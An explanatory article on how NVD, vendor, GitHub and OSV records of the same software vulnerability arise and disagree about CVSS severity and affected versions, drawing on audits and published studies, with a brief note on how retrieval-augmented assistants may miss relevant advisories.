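# Conflicting vulnerability records in NVD, vendor, GitHub and OSV advisories, and how AI assistants choose among them

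## What are the NVD, vendor, GitHub and OSV records, and how does one flaw come to have all of them?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers did not intend, such as reading private data or taking over the machine. Several organisations usually publish a description of the same flaw. The company or project that makes the software issues a vendor advisory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps an entry for the flaw in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). If the software is open source, the flaw often also has entries in the GitHub Advisory Database, run by the code-hosting company GitHub, and in osv.dev, which Google maintains in a format called OSV (Open Source Vulnerability). The records share a number, the CVE ID (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which identifies the flaw.

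Two records of the same flaw may give different severities, lists of affected versions, or first safe versions. Administrators rely on these records to decide what to update first, and AI assistants that answer security questions read them too. How much a match or mismatch means depends on who wrote each record and how much of it they copied from elsewhere.

### From a report to a CVE record

A convenient example is Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), a flaw in Log4j, the Apache Software Foundation's Java library for writing log messages. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) uses it to trace how information about a flaw passes from one public system to the next.

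According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the person who found the flaw first requests an ID, either from the CVE program's own assignment team or from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation permitted to assign CVE IDs and publish the first record. The CNA uses a decision tree to determine whether the report belongs on the CVE list, and counting rules to determine whether it needs one ID or several. An ID whose details are not yet published is tagged RESERVED, a report that fails to qualify is marked REJECTED, and a flaw whose existence the vendor contests can be tagged DISPUTED.

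By mid-2025 there were 458 CNAs in 40 countries (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*). They include software vendors, open-source projects, security researchers, national emergency response teams and bug bounty platforms. Apache is the CNA for its own projects, so it wrote the first official record of Log4Shell. A CNA's record contains a description, product and version information, links to advisories or patches, and optionally a severity score.

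The vendor advisory appears at about the same time, sometimes earlier, and is often the most detailed account. Mandl and Mandl note that for Log4Shell, the CVE and NVD records gave a general description, while project advisories and package databases had more precise information on versions, updates and stopgap measures. One CVE ID can also have many vendor advisories, because each company that ships the affected library inside its own product may issue one for that product.

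These notices are hard to collect by machine. For *Navigating the Patchwork* (2025), Thompson, Boshar and colleagues searched the websites of 718 organisations: CNAs, plus vendors named in US government advisories on industrial and medical equipment. They found public advisories at 94.7% of the CNAs and 38.4% of the equipment vendors. Only 30 of the 460 organisations with public advisories offered them as structured data. Nearly all the others used web pages or PDFs whose contents varied from one notice to the next, and more than a third gave no severity assessment.

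### The NVD entry

A CVE record usually reaches the NVD within an hour of its publication, with its description and reference links unchanged. NIST does not control them, and according to NIST's *CVE FAQs*, anyone who wants them changed has to ask the CVE program.

NIST calls what it adds "enrichment". An analyst reads the linked material, searches the web for more, labels each link (as a patch or a vendor advisory, for example) and picks a category for the type of weakness. The analyst then handles the severity metrics and lists the affected products, and an experienced colleague checks the result. The analyst works from public information, often a paragraph of text and a few links, while a vendor scoring its own product can also use the source code and private test results. For years NIST deliberately did not simply copy other parties' severity ratings, which gave readers a second judgement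 to compare with the vendor's.

### The GitHub advisory, reviewed or unreviewed

Every entry in the GitHub Advisory Database has its own ID, which begins with GHSA. For example, Log4Shell's is GHSA-jfh8-c2jp-5v3q. Entries vary greatly in how much work went into them, and you can't tell how much from the ID.

GitHub's documentation, *About the GitHub Advisory Database*, distinguishes reviewed advisories from unreviewed ones. GitHub's staff check that a reviewed advisory is valid and its description complete, and they link the flaw to a named package in one of twelve supported ecosystems, including npm for JavaScript, Maven for Java and pip for Python. Unreviewed advisories arrive automatically from the NVD's data feed, and nobody at GitHub checks them for validity or completeness. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for alerting developers to vulnerable packages in their projects, uses only reviewed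 advisories for its alerts.

GitHub added unreviewed advisories to its database in December 2021. Until then, the database held only entries that GitHub's Security Lab had approved, so searches for other flaws found nothing. GitHub's *advisory database now includes an unreviewed advisories section* (2021) presents automatic copies of NVD entries as the remedy. The copies fill the gap, but each is essentially the NVD entry under a different number.

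Some reviewed advisories begin as reports that maintainers file on GitHub, in which case the project's own notice is the vendor advisory. Others come from the NVD or from databases that the Python, Ruby, Rust, Go and PHP communities maintain. Anyone can propose edits to any detail, including severity, and GitHub's curators accept or reject them.

### The OSV entry

OSV.dev mostly gathers records written by others. Its sources, listed in *Data sources*, include the GitHub Advisory Database, the databases for Python, Go and Rust packages, and several Linux distributions. GitHub already publishes its advisories in the OSV format, so OSV.dev doesn't need to convert them.

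OSV.dev also converts CVE records. It used to rely on the NVD's product data for this, but now reads what the CNAs publish directly from the CVE List, so it doesn't have to wait for NIST. According to OSV.dev's *Faster, Cleaner CVE Data*, the conversion covers only flaws for which OSV.dev can identify an open-source code repository and match the versions to tags or commits in it. Because of this conversion, Log4Shell has two entries at osv.dev, one under its CVE ID and one under its GHSA number.

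When a source deletes a record, OSV.dev keeps its own copy and either marks it as withdrawn or leaves it as valid, depending on the technical method used to import the record. OSV.dev calls the surviving copies orphans in its *Frequently Asked Questions* and promises to change this.

Many flaws never get all four records. *Connecting the Dots* (Boles, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2025) looked up the ten vulnerabilities that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed as the most routinely exploited in 2023. The NVD and GitHub had entries for all ten. OSV.dev had only Log4Shell, because the other nine are in commercial products such as Citrix and Cisco network equipment. GitHub's entries for those nine are presumably unreviewed copies, since its reviewers deal with open-source packages.

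### How a record states severity

Most records express severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, the non-profit association of incident response teams that owns the standard, defines eight base metrics in version 3.1. An analyst picks one value for each metric, and every value except those for Scope has a fixed numerical weight.

| Base metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
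|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How near the attacker must get | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low 0.68 and High 0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take some action | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
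| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary into other components | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information leaks | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The CVSS vector is the list of chosen values written as one line, for example `CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:H/UI:R/S:U/C:L/I:L/A:N`. The score follows from it mechanically. When Scope is Unchanged, the formulas are:

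- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Score = Impact + Exploitability, with a ceiling of 10, rounded up to one decimal place (or 0 if Impact is 0)

For the example vector, Impact comes to 2.51 and Exploitability to 0.90, so the score is 3.5.

Scores fall into four severity bands: Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0). A score of 0.0 counts as None. The example is in the Low band. Suppose a second analyst reads the same description and concludes that the attacker needs no privileges. Changing PR from High to None, just one of the eight judgements, raises Exploitability to 2.84 and the score to 5.4, which is Medium.

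Two records can also agree on the score but disagree about what the flaw does. The three impact metrics share the same weights, so a flaw that leaks some data and lets the attacker alter some gets the same score as one that leaks some data and slows the service down. A careful comparison therefore uses vectors. The severity label also depends on the version of the standard. The older CVSS 2.0 has no Critical band, and the NVD labels everything from 7.0 to 10.0 High, as NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* shows.

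### How a record states which software is affected

The NVD identifies products with Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) names. The name for Log4j 2.14.1 begins `cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:2.14.1`, where "a" stands for application and is followed by the vendor, product and version. Asterisks fill the remaining fields. To cover a range of versions, an NVD entry replaces the version with a wildcard and adds a lower limit, an upper limit or both, each inclusive or exclusive.

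An OSV record names a package as developers install it. The affected part of Log4j, for example, has the Maven name `org.apache.logging.log4j:log4j-core`. This name identifies one package within Log4j, whereas the CPE name identifies only the product. A program has to establish that the two records concern the same software before it can compare them, and Mandl and Mandl find no consistently unambiguous mapping between such naming schemes.

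The OSV format states the affected range as a series of events. "Introduced" gives the first version with the flaw. The range ends with either "fixed", the first version without the flaw, or "last_affected", the last version known to have it. According to code comments in *osv-db 0.3.0*, a software library for reading OSV records, the range includes the "introduced" and "last_affected" versions but not the "fixed" version. OSV.dev's *Properties of a High Quality OSV Record* requires "introduced", forbids using both "fixed" and "last_affected" in the same series of events, and recommends "fixed" because it leads to fewer missed vulnerabilities.

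Suppose a flaw enters a package in version 1.3, remains in 1.4, and is removed in 1.5. A range ending in "fixed: 1.5" and one ending in "last_affected: 1.4" initially cover the same releases. If the maintainers later release 1.4.1 without the fix, the first range includes it but the second omits it. A record with only "last_affected" also doesn't identify a fixed version for the user to install.

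Neither format handles backports easily. A backport applies a fix from the original, or "upstream", project to an older release without upgrading that release to the newer upstream version. Linux distributions do this routinely because their users want security fixes without new features. Suppose the upstream project fixes a library in version 2.6, and a distribution that ships version 2.4 copies the fix into its own 2.4 package. The upstream advisory will list 2.6 as the fixed version and the distribution's will list a patched build of 2.4, and both will be correct. A scanner that compares only the upstream version numbers will report the patched machine as vulnerable.

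### How the records point to one another

An alias is a link stating that two identifiers in different databases name the same flaw. Boles and colleagues explain that in the OSV format, two identifiers are aliases only if every piece of software that has one flaw also has the other, and one patch removes both. A looser link, "related", joins entries that resemble each other or that bundle several flaws. A Debian security notice, for example, may cover many CVE IDs, so it cannot be an alias of any single one. Distributors' notices now have their own link type, "upstream", which links to the source CVE. OSV.dev's *Supporting the upstream field in OSV* lists Red Hat, Debian, Ubuntu and SUSE among those whose records use it.

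Boles and colleagues loaded all three databases into one graph in March 2025. The graph held 774,077 entries, of which 621,266 had an alias. The other 152,811 had no counterpart in another database, and 132,216 of those came from OSV. Many of these are probably distributors' notices, which have looser links. A tool that follows only aliases will miss these notices and much of the information about backports.

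### NIST's change of April 2026

For most of its history, the NVD aimed to analyse every CVE, but it fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up. NIST announced that it was dropping this aim on 15 April 2026, in *NIST Updates NVD Operations to Address Record CVE Growth* (NIST, 2026). CVE submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. NIST enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog remained.

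NIST now gives priority to three groups of CVEs:

- those in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, with a target of one business day
- those in software that the US federal government uses
- those in "critical software" as a 2021 presidential order defines it

Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs going forward* lists operating systems, web browsers, identity management, backup and remote-access tools in the critical group, along with some libraries that such software needs to run. Everything else still gets an NVD entry, but with the lowest priority and no date for enrichment. NIST moved its backlog, all the unenriched CVEs that the NVD had published before 1 March 2026, into a category called "Not Scheduled". It may return to them as resources allow, and anyone can email to request enrichment of a particular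 CVE.

NIST also stopped routinely scoring CVEs that the CNA has already scored, which probably matters more than the backlog to anyone comparing records. Under the old policy, a scored CVE was supposed to have independent ratings from both the CNA and NIST, but the NIST rating was often missing. In data up to January 2025, Zhang and colleagues found 72,122 CVEs with a CNA rating under CVSS 3.1, of which only 44,180 also had a NIST rating. A single rating is now the norm, and a CVE may have none if the CNA hasn't scored it and it falls outside NIST's priorities.

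Fewer people now assign severity scores, but the number of places that display them has not fallen. The CNA's rating appears in the NVD entry, is copied from there into an unreviewed GitHub advisory, and can reach osv.dev through the CVE List. A reader who finds the same severity in all three may therefore be seeing a single analyst's judgement. NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that a lone CNA score on an entry marked "Analyzed" may look like a score that NIST has endorsed. But under the current process, nobody has to check the CNA's score, though an analyst may add a rival one after noticing during other work that it lacks support.

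Some records still contain a second opinion about a flaw. GitHub's curators can accept a different severity for a reviewed advisory, a Linux distributor can rate the flaw as it affects its own build, and CISA has authority to add data to other organisations' CVE records.

The pressure behind the change has grown since April. CVE disclosures for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), more than twice the number NIST enriched in its record year. In August NIST asked the public how to rebuild the NVD around automation and AI, with 30 questions and a deadline of 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September CISA set out a framework for improving the quality of CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). Better data from the CNAs would help, because many later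 records now repeat it.

### What a retrieval-augmented assistant is

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which may predate the flaw. A retrieval-augmented assistant fetches documents first and then answers from them. If someone asks which version of log4j-core fixes CVE-2021-44228, for example, the retriever searches a collection of documents, or the web, and ranks the passages it finds by how well they seem to fit the question. The software then gives the model the question and only the "top k" passages, where k is a number the designer sets, perhaps five. If the NVD entry, its unreviewed GitHub copy and a converted OSV record take three of the five places, the vendor advisory with the backport may rank sixth, in which case the model never receives it.

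## How often do the records disagree about severity?

When NIST and a CNA both score a flaw, their CVSS vectors differ more often than they match. In the largest comparison, of about 44,000 CVEs, at least 61% of the vectors differ. Other counts range from 13% to 90%, mainly because they use different units and some include copied records.

### How one metric changes the severity band

GitHub, which acted as the CNA, and NIST both scored CVE-2026-40898, and they differ on only one of the eight base metrics. GitHub rates Availability Low, while NIST rates it High. They agree that an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, under ordinary conditions, without privileges or help from a user. They also agree that the damage stays within one component and that no data leaks or changes.

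The metrics they agree on give both of them the same exploitability:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Confidentiality and Integrity are both None, so each contributes 0 and the impact depends on Availability alone:

- With Availability Low, Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0)(1 − 0.22)] = 1.412. The sum is 5.299, which rounds up to 5.3 (Medium).
- With Availability High, Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0)(1 − 0.56)] = 3.595. The sum is 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5 (High).

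NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/23/2026* (2026) gives NIST's reason as "No limiting factors for availability listed". In other words, NIST's analyst chose the higher value because nothing in the public information showed that the disruption would be partial. A company that patches High flaws within a week and Medium flaws within a month would have three more weeks to act if it used GitHub's score.

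### NIST's audit of GitHub's scores

This CVE comes from one of the audits that NIST runs under its Collaborative Vulnerability Metadata Acceptance Process (CVMAP), which checks how closely each CNA's data matches NIST's. According to NVD's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels*, NIST takes the last 40 CVEs for which the CNA submitted or updated a vector, compares all eight metrics with its own analyst's values, and divides the number of matches by 320.

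A CNA that reaches 70% becomes a "Contributor", and one that reaches 95% becomes a "Provider". According to NVD's *Understanding Acceptance Levels*, the NVD treats a Provider's scores as equal to its own, and its analysts may review as few as one in ten of the Provider's submissions. Most of a Provider's scores may therefore have no independent NVD review.

GitHub's result on 23 June 2026 was 78.1%, meaning that 250 of 320 individual metric values matched. The full vector, with all eight metrics, matched for only four of the 40 CVEs. Another 18 differed in one metric, 11 in two, and the remaining seven in three to five.

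GitHub's and NIST's vectors give scores in different severity bands for 23 of the 40 CVEs. NIST's band is higher in 19 of those 23. The widest gap is for CVE-2023-42456, which scores 3.3 (Low) with GitHub's vector and 8.1 (High) with NIST's. In 12 of the 18 CVEs whose vectors differ in only one metric, that difference changes the band.

Attack Complexity accounts for 18 of the 70 mismatches, more than any other metric. GitHub rated it High for 23 CVEs, and NIST agreed on five of them. NIST usually explains that its analyst found no race condition (an attack that depends on exact timing), no need for a target-specific secret, and no need for the attacker to intercept traffic.

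Forty CVEs is a small sample, and NIST doesn't draw it at random. NVD's reports put GitHub at 74.4% on 9 October 2025, 82.5% on 27 June 2026 (four days after the 78.1% result) and 83.4% on 15 July. NIST stopped routinely rescoring CVEs in April 2026, so the recent audits may also over-represent flaws that an analyst had some reason to re-examine. They cover only the scores that GitHub submits as a CNA, which leaves out many entries in its advisory database.

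### Disagreement across all CNAs

Zhang and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger set of 44,180 CVEs that both NIST and a CNA had scored under CVSS 3.1 by January 2025. They measured the distance between two vectors as how many of the eight metrics differ between them. CVE-2026-40898, for example, would have a distance of 1. They then took the median distance for each CNA.

For 194 of 266 CNAs (73%), the median was at least 1, meaning that about half or more of each one's vectors differ from NIST's. The 73% figure gives every CNA the same weight, whether it published a handful of CVEs or, like GitHub, more than 5,000.

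The regression data in the same paper give a rate per CVE, which is more useful to someone looking up a single flaw. Of 43,997 CVEs, 26,931 (61%) had both different vectors and different scores. The share with different vectors must be somewhat higher, because different vectors can produce the same score.

Agreement with NIST varies widely between CNAs. Across the 335 CVEs that both Oracle and NIST scored, only five metric values differ. VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database that is also a CNA, typically differs from NIST on three of the eight metrics. GitHub matches NIST on 81.4% of metric values across 5,441 CVEs. This is within the range of the recent audits, which suggests that the audits are not wildly unrepresentative.

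Across the 20 CNAs with the most data, 84% of metric values match, but most vectors still differ because a vector matches only if all eight of its values do. If each value had an independent 84% chance of matching, only about a quarter of vectors would match. The actual share is higher because mismatches tend to cluster in the same CVEs, but it is still a minority.

### Which metrics differ

The paper's counts for those 20 CNAs cover 33,831 CVEs. VulDB's pattern is so unusual that the rates are worth looking at with and without it.

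| Base metric | CVEs on which the CNA and NIST differ | The same, without VulDB |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Attack Complexity | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| Privileges Required | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| User Interaction | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Scope | 13.9% | 12.4% |
| Confidentiality | 25.8% | 16.6% |
| Integrity | 22.3% | 16.6% |
| Availability | 23.3% | 17.2% |

Zhang and colleagues name Attack Complexity, User Interaction and the three impact metrics as the main sources of disagreement. The counts support this for the impact metrics, but CNAs and NIST differ about Privileges Required and Scope at least as often as about Attack Complexity and User Interaction. They differ less often about Attack Vector, presumably because even a short description usually makes clear whether an attack works over a network.

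Some CNAs disagree with NIST especially often on Attack Complexity or User Interaction. Intel and NIST differ on Attack Complexity for half of the 540 CVEs they both scored. Wordfence, which specialises in WordPress security, differs from NIST on User Interaction for 957 of 2,132 CVEs, but rarely on Attack Vector. For CVE-2023-7063, the difference in User Interaction alone put the two scores in different severity bands. Disagreement this concentrated looks more like two organisations applying different rules to the same situation than like scattered mistakes.

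Each organisation is also somewhat inconsistent in its own scoring. The same paper covers 159 groups of Microsoft CVEs that share a description, a weakness category and a product. Microsoft assigned differing vectors within 75 of the groups, and NIST within 62. Some of these differences may be justified, because two flaws with the same boilerplate description can do different damage, but a reader who has only the description can't tell which ones are.

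*The Flaw Within* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the NVD alone, reached a similar result. It used language-processing software to group 124,034 entries by the meaning of their descriptions. About one entry in ten belonged to a group with similar descriptions but inconsistent scores. So even if NIST scored every flaw itself, scores would still vary a fair amount.

### Which CNAs disagree, and in which direction

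The CVE program sorts CNAs into types, and an organisation can belong to more than one. Zhang and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate how the type of CNA affects the odds of disagreement, meaning the chance of disagreeing divided by the chance of agreeing. The model also included who scored first, the length of the description and whether the two sides chose the same weakness category.

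Disagreement was more likely when the CNA scored first than when NIST did. The odds were about eight times as high for a CNA outside all six types in the table below, nearly 10 times as high for open-source projects, 2.7 times for vendors and only 1.2 times for researchers. One possible reason is that a CNA scoring second can see NIST's score and adopt it, in which case the match is not independent confirmation.

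The effect of a CNA's type depends on who went first, so each type needs two figures. Both come from adding the paper's coefficients, and each compares CNAs of that type with all other CNAs.

| Type of CNA | Odds ratio when NIST scored first | Odds ratio when the CNA scored first |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| Vendor | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| National emergency response team (CERT) | 1.8 | 0.50 |
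| Bug bounty provider | 1.6 (not significant) | 11 |
| Open source | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Hosted service | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The figures in the first column apply only where NIST scored first. The paper presents them as general effects, so it describes vendors as about twice as likely to disagree (strictly, their odds are 1.9 times as high). When vendors score first, they are less likely than other CNAs to end up with a different vector from NIST's. The paper attributes this to NIST's analysts, who tend to follow vendors because vendors know their own products. The bug bounty figures deserve less weight, because only four CNAs are of that type.

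A second regression, on the 26,931 CVEs with different scores, estimates the direction of the difference. Vendors get a coefficient of +1.2 points and CERTs about the same, and the paper concludes that both score flaws higher than NIST does. But the coefficient compares vendors with other CNAs, and the typical CNA in this regression scores well below NIST (the constant is −1.5). For a vendor's CVE with a 40-word description, the regression predicts a score about 0.2 points below NIST's. For a researcher's, it predicts a score about 2.5 points below if NIST scored first and 1.7 below if the researcher did.

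On this reading, NIST usually gives the higher severity rating, as it did in the GitHub audit. That would fit what NVD analysts told the researchers: they may assume the worst case when key information is missing. Sonatype, a company that sells software-security tools, also thinks the NVD scores too high. According to Expert Insights' *Research Reveals Major Flaws In CVE Program*, the NVD put nearly 62% of the open-source CVEs from 2025 that it had scored in a higher severity band than Sonatype did, and only about 19% in the same band. Sonatype has a commercial interest in its own ratings looking better than the free ones.

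None of this predicts the score difference for a particular flaw very well. The second regression explains only about 12% of the variation in those differences, so a given vendor's score may well be higher than NIST's.

### Why linked records mostly agree

Boles and colleagues found far less disagreement. They used the aliases in their graph of NVD, GitHub and OSV entries to pair records of the same flaw, then compared the vectors if both records used the same CVSS version. Of 214,696 pairs with CVSS 3.1 vectors, 27,408 (12.8%) differed. The rates were lower for CVSS 3.0 (65 of 16,729 pairs, or 0.4%) and CVSS 4.0 (392 of 6,971, or 5.6%).

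In many of these pairs, one record is a copy of the other, as with GitHub's unreviewed advisories and OSV.dev's imports from GitHub. Their severity ratings match unless one record has changed since it was copied. One flaw can also produce several pairs, and Log4Shell's four entries can form up to six, although far fewer than four analysts scored it independently.

In the study, all the CVSS 3.1 scores for the ten vulnerabilities that attackers exploited most routinely in 2023 agreed across the databases. Copying also makes this result less reassuring, because GitHub's entries for nine of the ten are presumably unreviewed copies of the NVD's.

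*The Consensus Engine*, a project by J. Gamblin at RogoLabs, compares NVD scores with GitHub's for software packages. Only about 4.5% of the CVEs in its data have a score from both, and for those CVEs the two scores differ more often than they agree.

Even this comparison includes scores that neither NIST nor GitHub assigned. According to RogoLabs' *Methodology*, many of GitHub's scores come from maintainers or CNAs. In about 7% of the conflicts, the "NVD score" is the CNA's, because NIST never analysed the flaw. In about another 8%, the scores differ by exactly 0.1, which may come from rounding in different CVSS calculators and is one more reason to compare vectors.

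The main results are easier to reconcile once the unit is explicit:

| Comparison | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boles and colleagues | Pairs of linked records, including copies | 12.8% differ |
| NVD audit of GitHub, 23 June 2026 | Single metric values | 21.9% differ |
| The same audit | CVEs | 90% differ in at least one metric |
| Zhang and colleagues | CVEs that NIST and a CNA both scored | At least 61% differ |
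| Zhang and colleagues | CNAs | 73% have a median distance of at least 1 |

The 61% figure is the best guide to how often a second analyst would give a different answer. The 12.8% figure is closer to the disagreement rate a person would see when comparing two linked database entries without asking where the scores came from.

### Has agreement improved since 2025?

Zhang and colleagues report that the share of CNAs with a median distance of at least 1 from NIST fell from 48% in data up to January 2025 to 16% (27 of 174) for February 2025 to March 2026.

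Both percentages use the paper's "Consumer-View", which differs from the comparison behind the 73% figure. If only the CNA has scored a CVE, the Consumer-View sets the distance to 0, as if NIST had given the same score. This fairly describes how people read a lone score, but it means that the measured disagreement falls whenever NIST scores fewer CVEs.

Suppose a CNA publishes 100 scores a year, and NIST disagrees with 90% of those it checks. If NIST checks 60 of them, 54 will have a distance of at least 1, so the median is at least 1 and the CNA counts as divergent. If NIST checks only 50 the next year, 45 will differ, so the median drops to 0 and the CNA counts as agreeing, even though NIST still disagrees with 90% of the scores it checks. Because unchecked scores count as a distance of 0, the median is always 0 when NIST checks fewer than half of a CNA's scores, however many of those it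 disagrees with.

In the older data, 73% of CNAs were divergent when counting only CVEs with two scores. The Consumer-View lowers that to 48% without any change in scoring. At that time, NIST had scored about 61% of the CVEs that had a CNA score.

In a count by the security company VulnCheck, NIST was the primary source of 97% of about 120,000 CVSS 3 scores. Its coverage has since become much thinner, at least for open-source software. Sonatype found that 64% of open-source CVEs from 2025 had no NVD severity score, as Expert Insights reports. If NIST's coverage of a typical CNA was similar, most CNAs would automatically have a median of 0.

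Some of the improvement may still be real. CVE descriptions have become longer, and the share with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better descriptions may have brought the scores closer together. But in their regression, each extra word lowers the odds of disagreement by only about 0.2%, so 20 extra words would lower them by about 4%.

VulDB's median distance was 3 before 2025 and is still 3. It could have stayed there only if NIST kept scoring at least half of VulDB's CVEs, so the fall in coverage can't have hidden the disagreement, which hasn't shrunk. Samsung Mobile's median fell from 2 to 1, but that could reflect closer agreement, lower coverage or both.

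The fall from 48% to 16% is poor evidence that analysts now agree more. A comparison limited to CVEs with two scores would settle the question, but the paper has none for the later period. RogoLabs, which requires two scores, describes the disagreement as growing. The rate in the GitHub audits rose from 74% in October 2025 to 83% in July 2026, but it jumped by more than four points within four days in June, and GitHub's rate in the older data was already 81%.

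### What the choice of source does to severity predictions

The disagreement predates the rapid growth in the number of CNAs. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (Croft, Babar and Li, 2021) traced ten years of Firefox vulnerabilities through the original bug reports, Mozilla's advisories and the NVD, covering 2,455 bug reports and 1,329 CVE IDs.

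Mozilla gave 44% of the bugs a higher severity than the NVD did. In the newer data, the NVD usually gives the higher severity when the records disagree, but the scales were also different here. Mozilla used its own four levels, and the researchers had to add a Critical band to the NVD's CVSS 2.0 scores to match them. The two sources ranked the bugs in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (where 1 is perfect agreement). The severities in the initial bug reports correlated much more weakly, at 0.35 with Mozilla's advisories and 0.26 with the NVD.

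Only two of the ten vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 77 had the same relative rank in all three sources. Two others were in Mozilla's most urgent group but the NVD's least urgent one, so a team working in order of urgency would have started with them or left them until last, depending on which source it used.

Croft and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict severity from the text. When the text came from bug reports, replacing the bug reporters' own ratings with Mozilla's reduced performance from 0.18 to 0.04, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This is a 77% drop, but a small change in absolute terms because the classifiers were weak to begin with. Switching sources didn't always reduce performance. The classifiers predicted the NVD's ratings from Mozilla's descriptions better than they predicted Mozilla's own ratings.

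Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of test with a stronger model, CVSS-BERT, which predicts each of the eight metrics from a CVE description. They followed the original training procedure, removed descriptions that also appeared in the test data, and measured accuracy separately for each CNA. Accuracy dropped across the CNAs. It fell most on User Interaction for Wordfence's CVEs, by about 40% from the originally reported level. For VulDB's CVEs, it fell by similarly large amounts on Privileges Required and the impact metrics.

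These are the same metrics on which the two CNAs most often differ from NIST. A model that matched NIST perfectly would still be marked wrong on User Interaction for 45% of the Wordfence CVEs that NIST has also scored. Much of the apparent loss of skill probably comes from disagreement between the people who supplied the answers.

Other research has the same weakness. The researchers read 100 papers that mention CVSS from leading security and software-engineering conferences between 2021 and 2025. They judged that scoring disagreements could substantially affect the results of 25 of them. Some used the scores to choose which flaws to study, and others used them as the correct answers when testing a new tool. Such a tool can appear to improve or get worse only because its results are compared with a different source's scores.

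## How often do they disagree about affected and fixed versions?

Studies of version data often mix the question of whether two databases list different affected versions for the same flaw with the question of whether a database lists exactly the versions that contain it. Nobody seems to have published a large count of how often the NVD, GitHub and OSV give different ranges for the same flaw. Much more is known about how often the NVD's ranges differ from the code, at least for open-source software in C and C++. In the largest dataset, the NVD's affected range was wrong by at least one version for about 71% of 1,502 CVEs.

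The rate at which records disagree can be far from the rate at which they are wrong. For example, if GitHub and osv.dev both repeat a wrong version range from the CNA, the records agree but are all wrong.

### Differences between databases

In an early comparison, *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports* (2019), Dong and colleagues used their program VIEM to extract software names and version numbers from the prose of CVE descriptions and outside vulnerability reports. Only about 60% of these named exactly the same versions as the NVD's structured product lists. Some of the mismatches may not be real contradictions, since a researcher who tested one release may name only that one.

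Two databases can't agree on a flaw's affected versions unless they name the same package. *Identifying Affected Libraries and Their Ecosystems for Open Source Software Vulnerabilities* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared the databases of GitHub, GitLab and the security companies Veracode and Snyk, all of which feed security scanners. It used 18,633 flaws that at least two of the four cover. On average, a pair of databases gave different ecosystems (npm or Maven, for example) for 39.7% of the flaws they shared. Where the ecosystems matched, the pair named different packages for 26.9% of the flaws.

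Both averages count every pair equally, and one pair inflates the average for ecosystem disagreement. Veracode and Snyk gave the same ecosystem for only 8.7% of their 11,219 shared flaws. Without that pair, the average drops from 39.7% to 29.4%. By contrast, GitHub and GitLab gave the same ecosystem for 98.2% of their shared flaws, and the same packages for 87.9% of those.

To check the databases, the researchers spent 400 hours identifying the correct packages for 696 of the flaws by hand. GitHub's entries had an average precision of 0.875 (the share of named packages that were correct) and an average recall of 0.880 (the share of correct packages that were named). Both figures were above 0.98 for JavaScript packages on npm but only about 0.63 for Java packages on Maven.

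One of the Java cases is CVE-2021-22118, a flaw in the Spring framework's spring-web module. GitHub's advisory named spring-core, GitLab's named spring-webflux, and the NVD named only the framework as a whole. Users of spring-web can't use a version range listed for spring-core to check whether their copy is safe, even if every number in the range is right. GitHub corrected its entry after Wu and colleagues reported the mistake. They also reported batches of errors to all four database owners. Two replied, one correcting 48 of 62 errors and the other 62 of 78.

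*Bytecode-centric Detection of Known-to-be-vulnerable Dependencies in Java Projects* (2025) compares Jaralyzer, a tool that searches compiled Java packages for vulnerable code, with a rival tool, Eclipse Steady. For each finding on which the tools disagreed, the researchers consulted four advisories. In seven of 87 cases, the advisories contradicted one another and the researchers could not decide which tool was right. Because the tools already disagreed about these findings, such conflicts are probably less common for ordinary ones.

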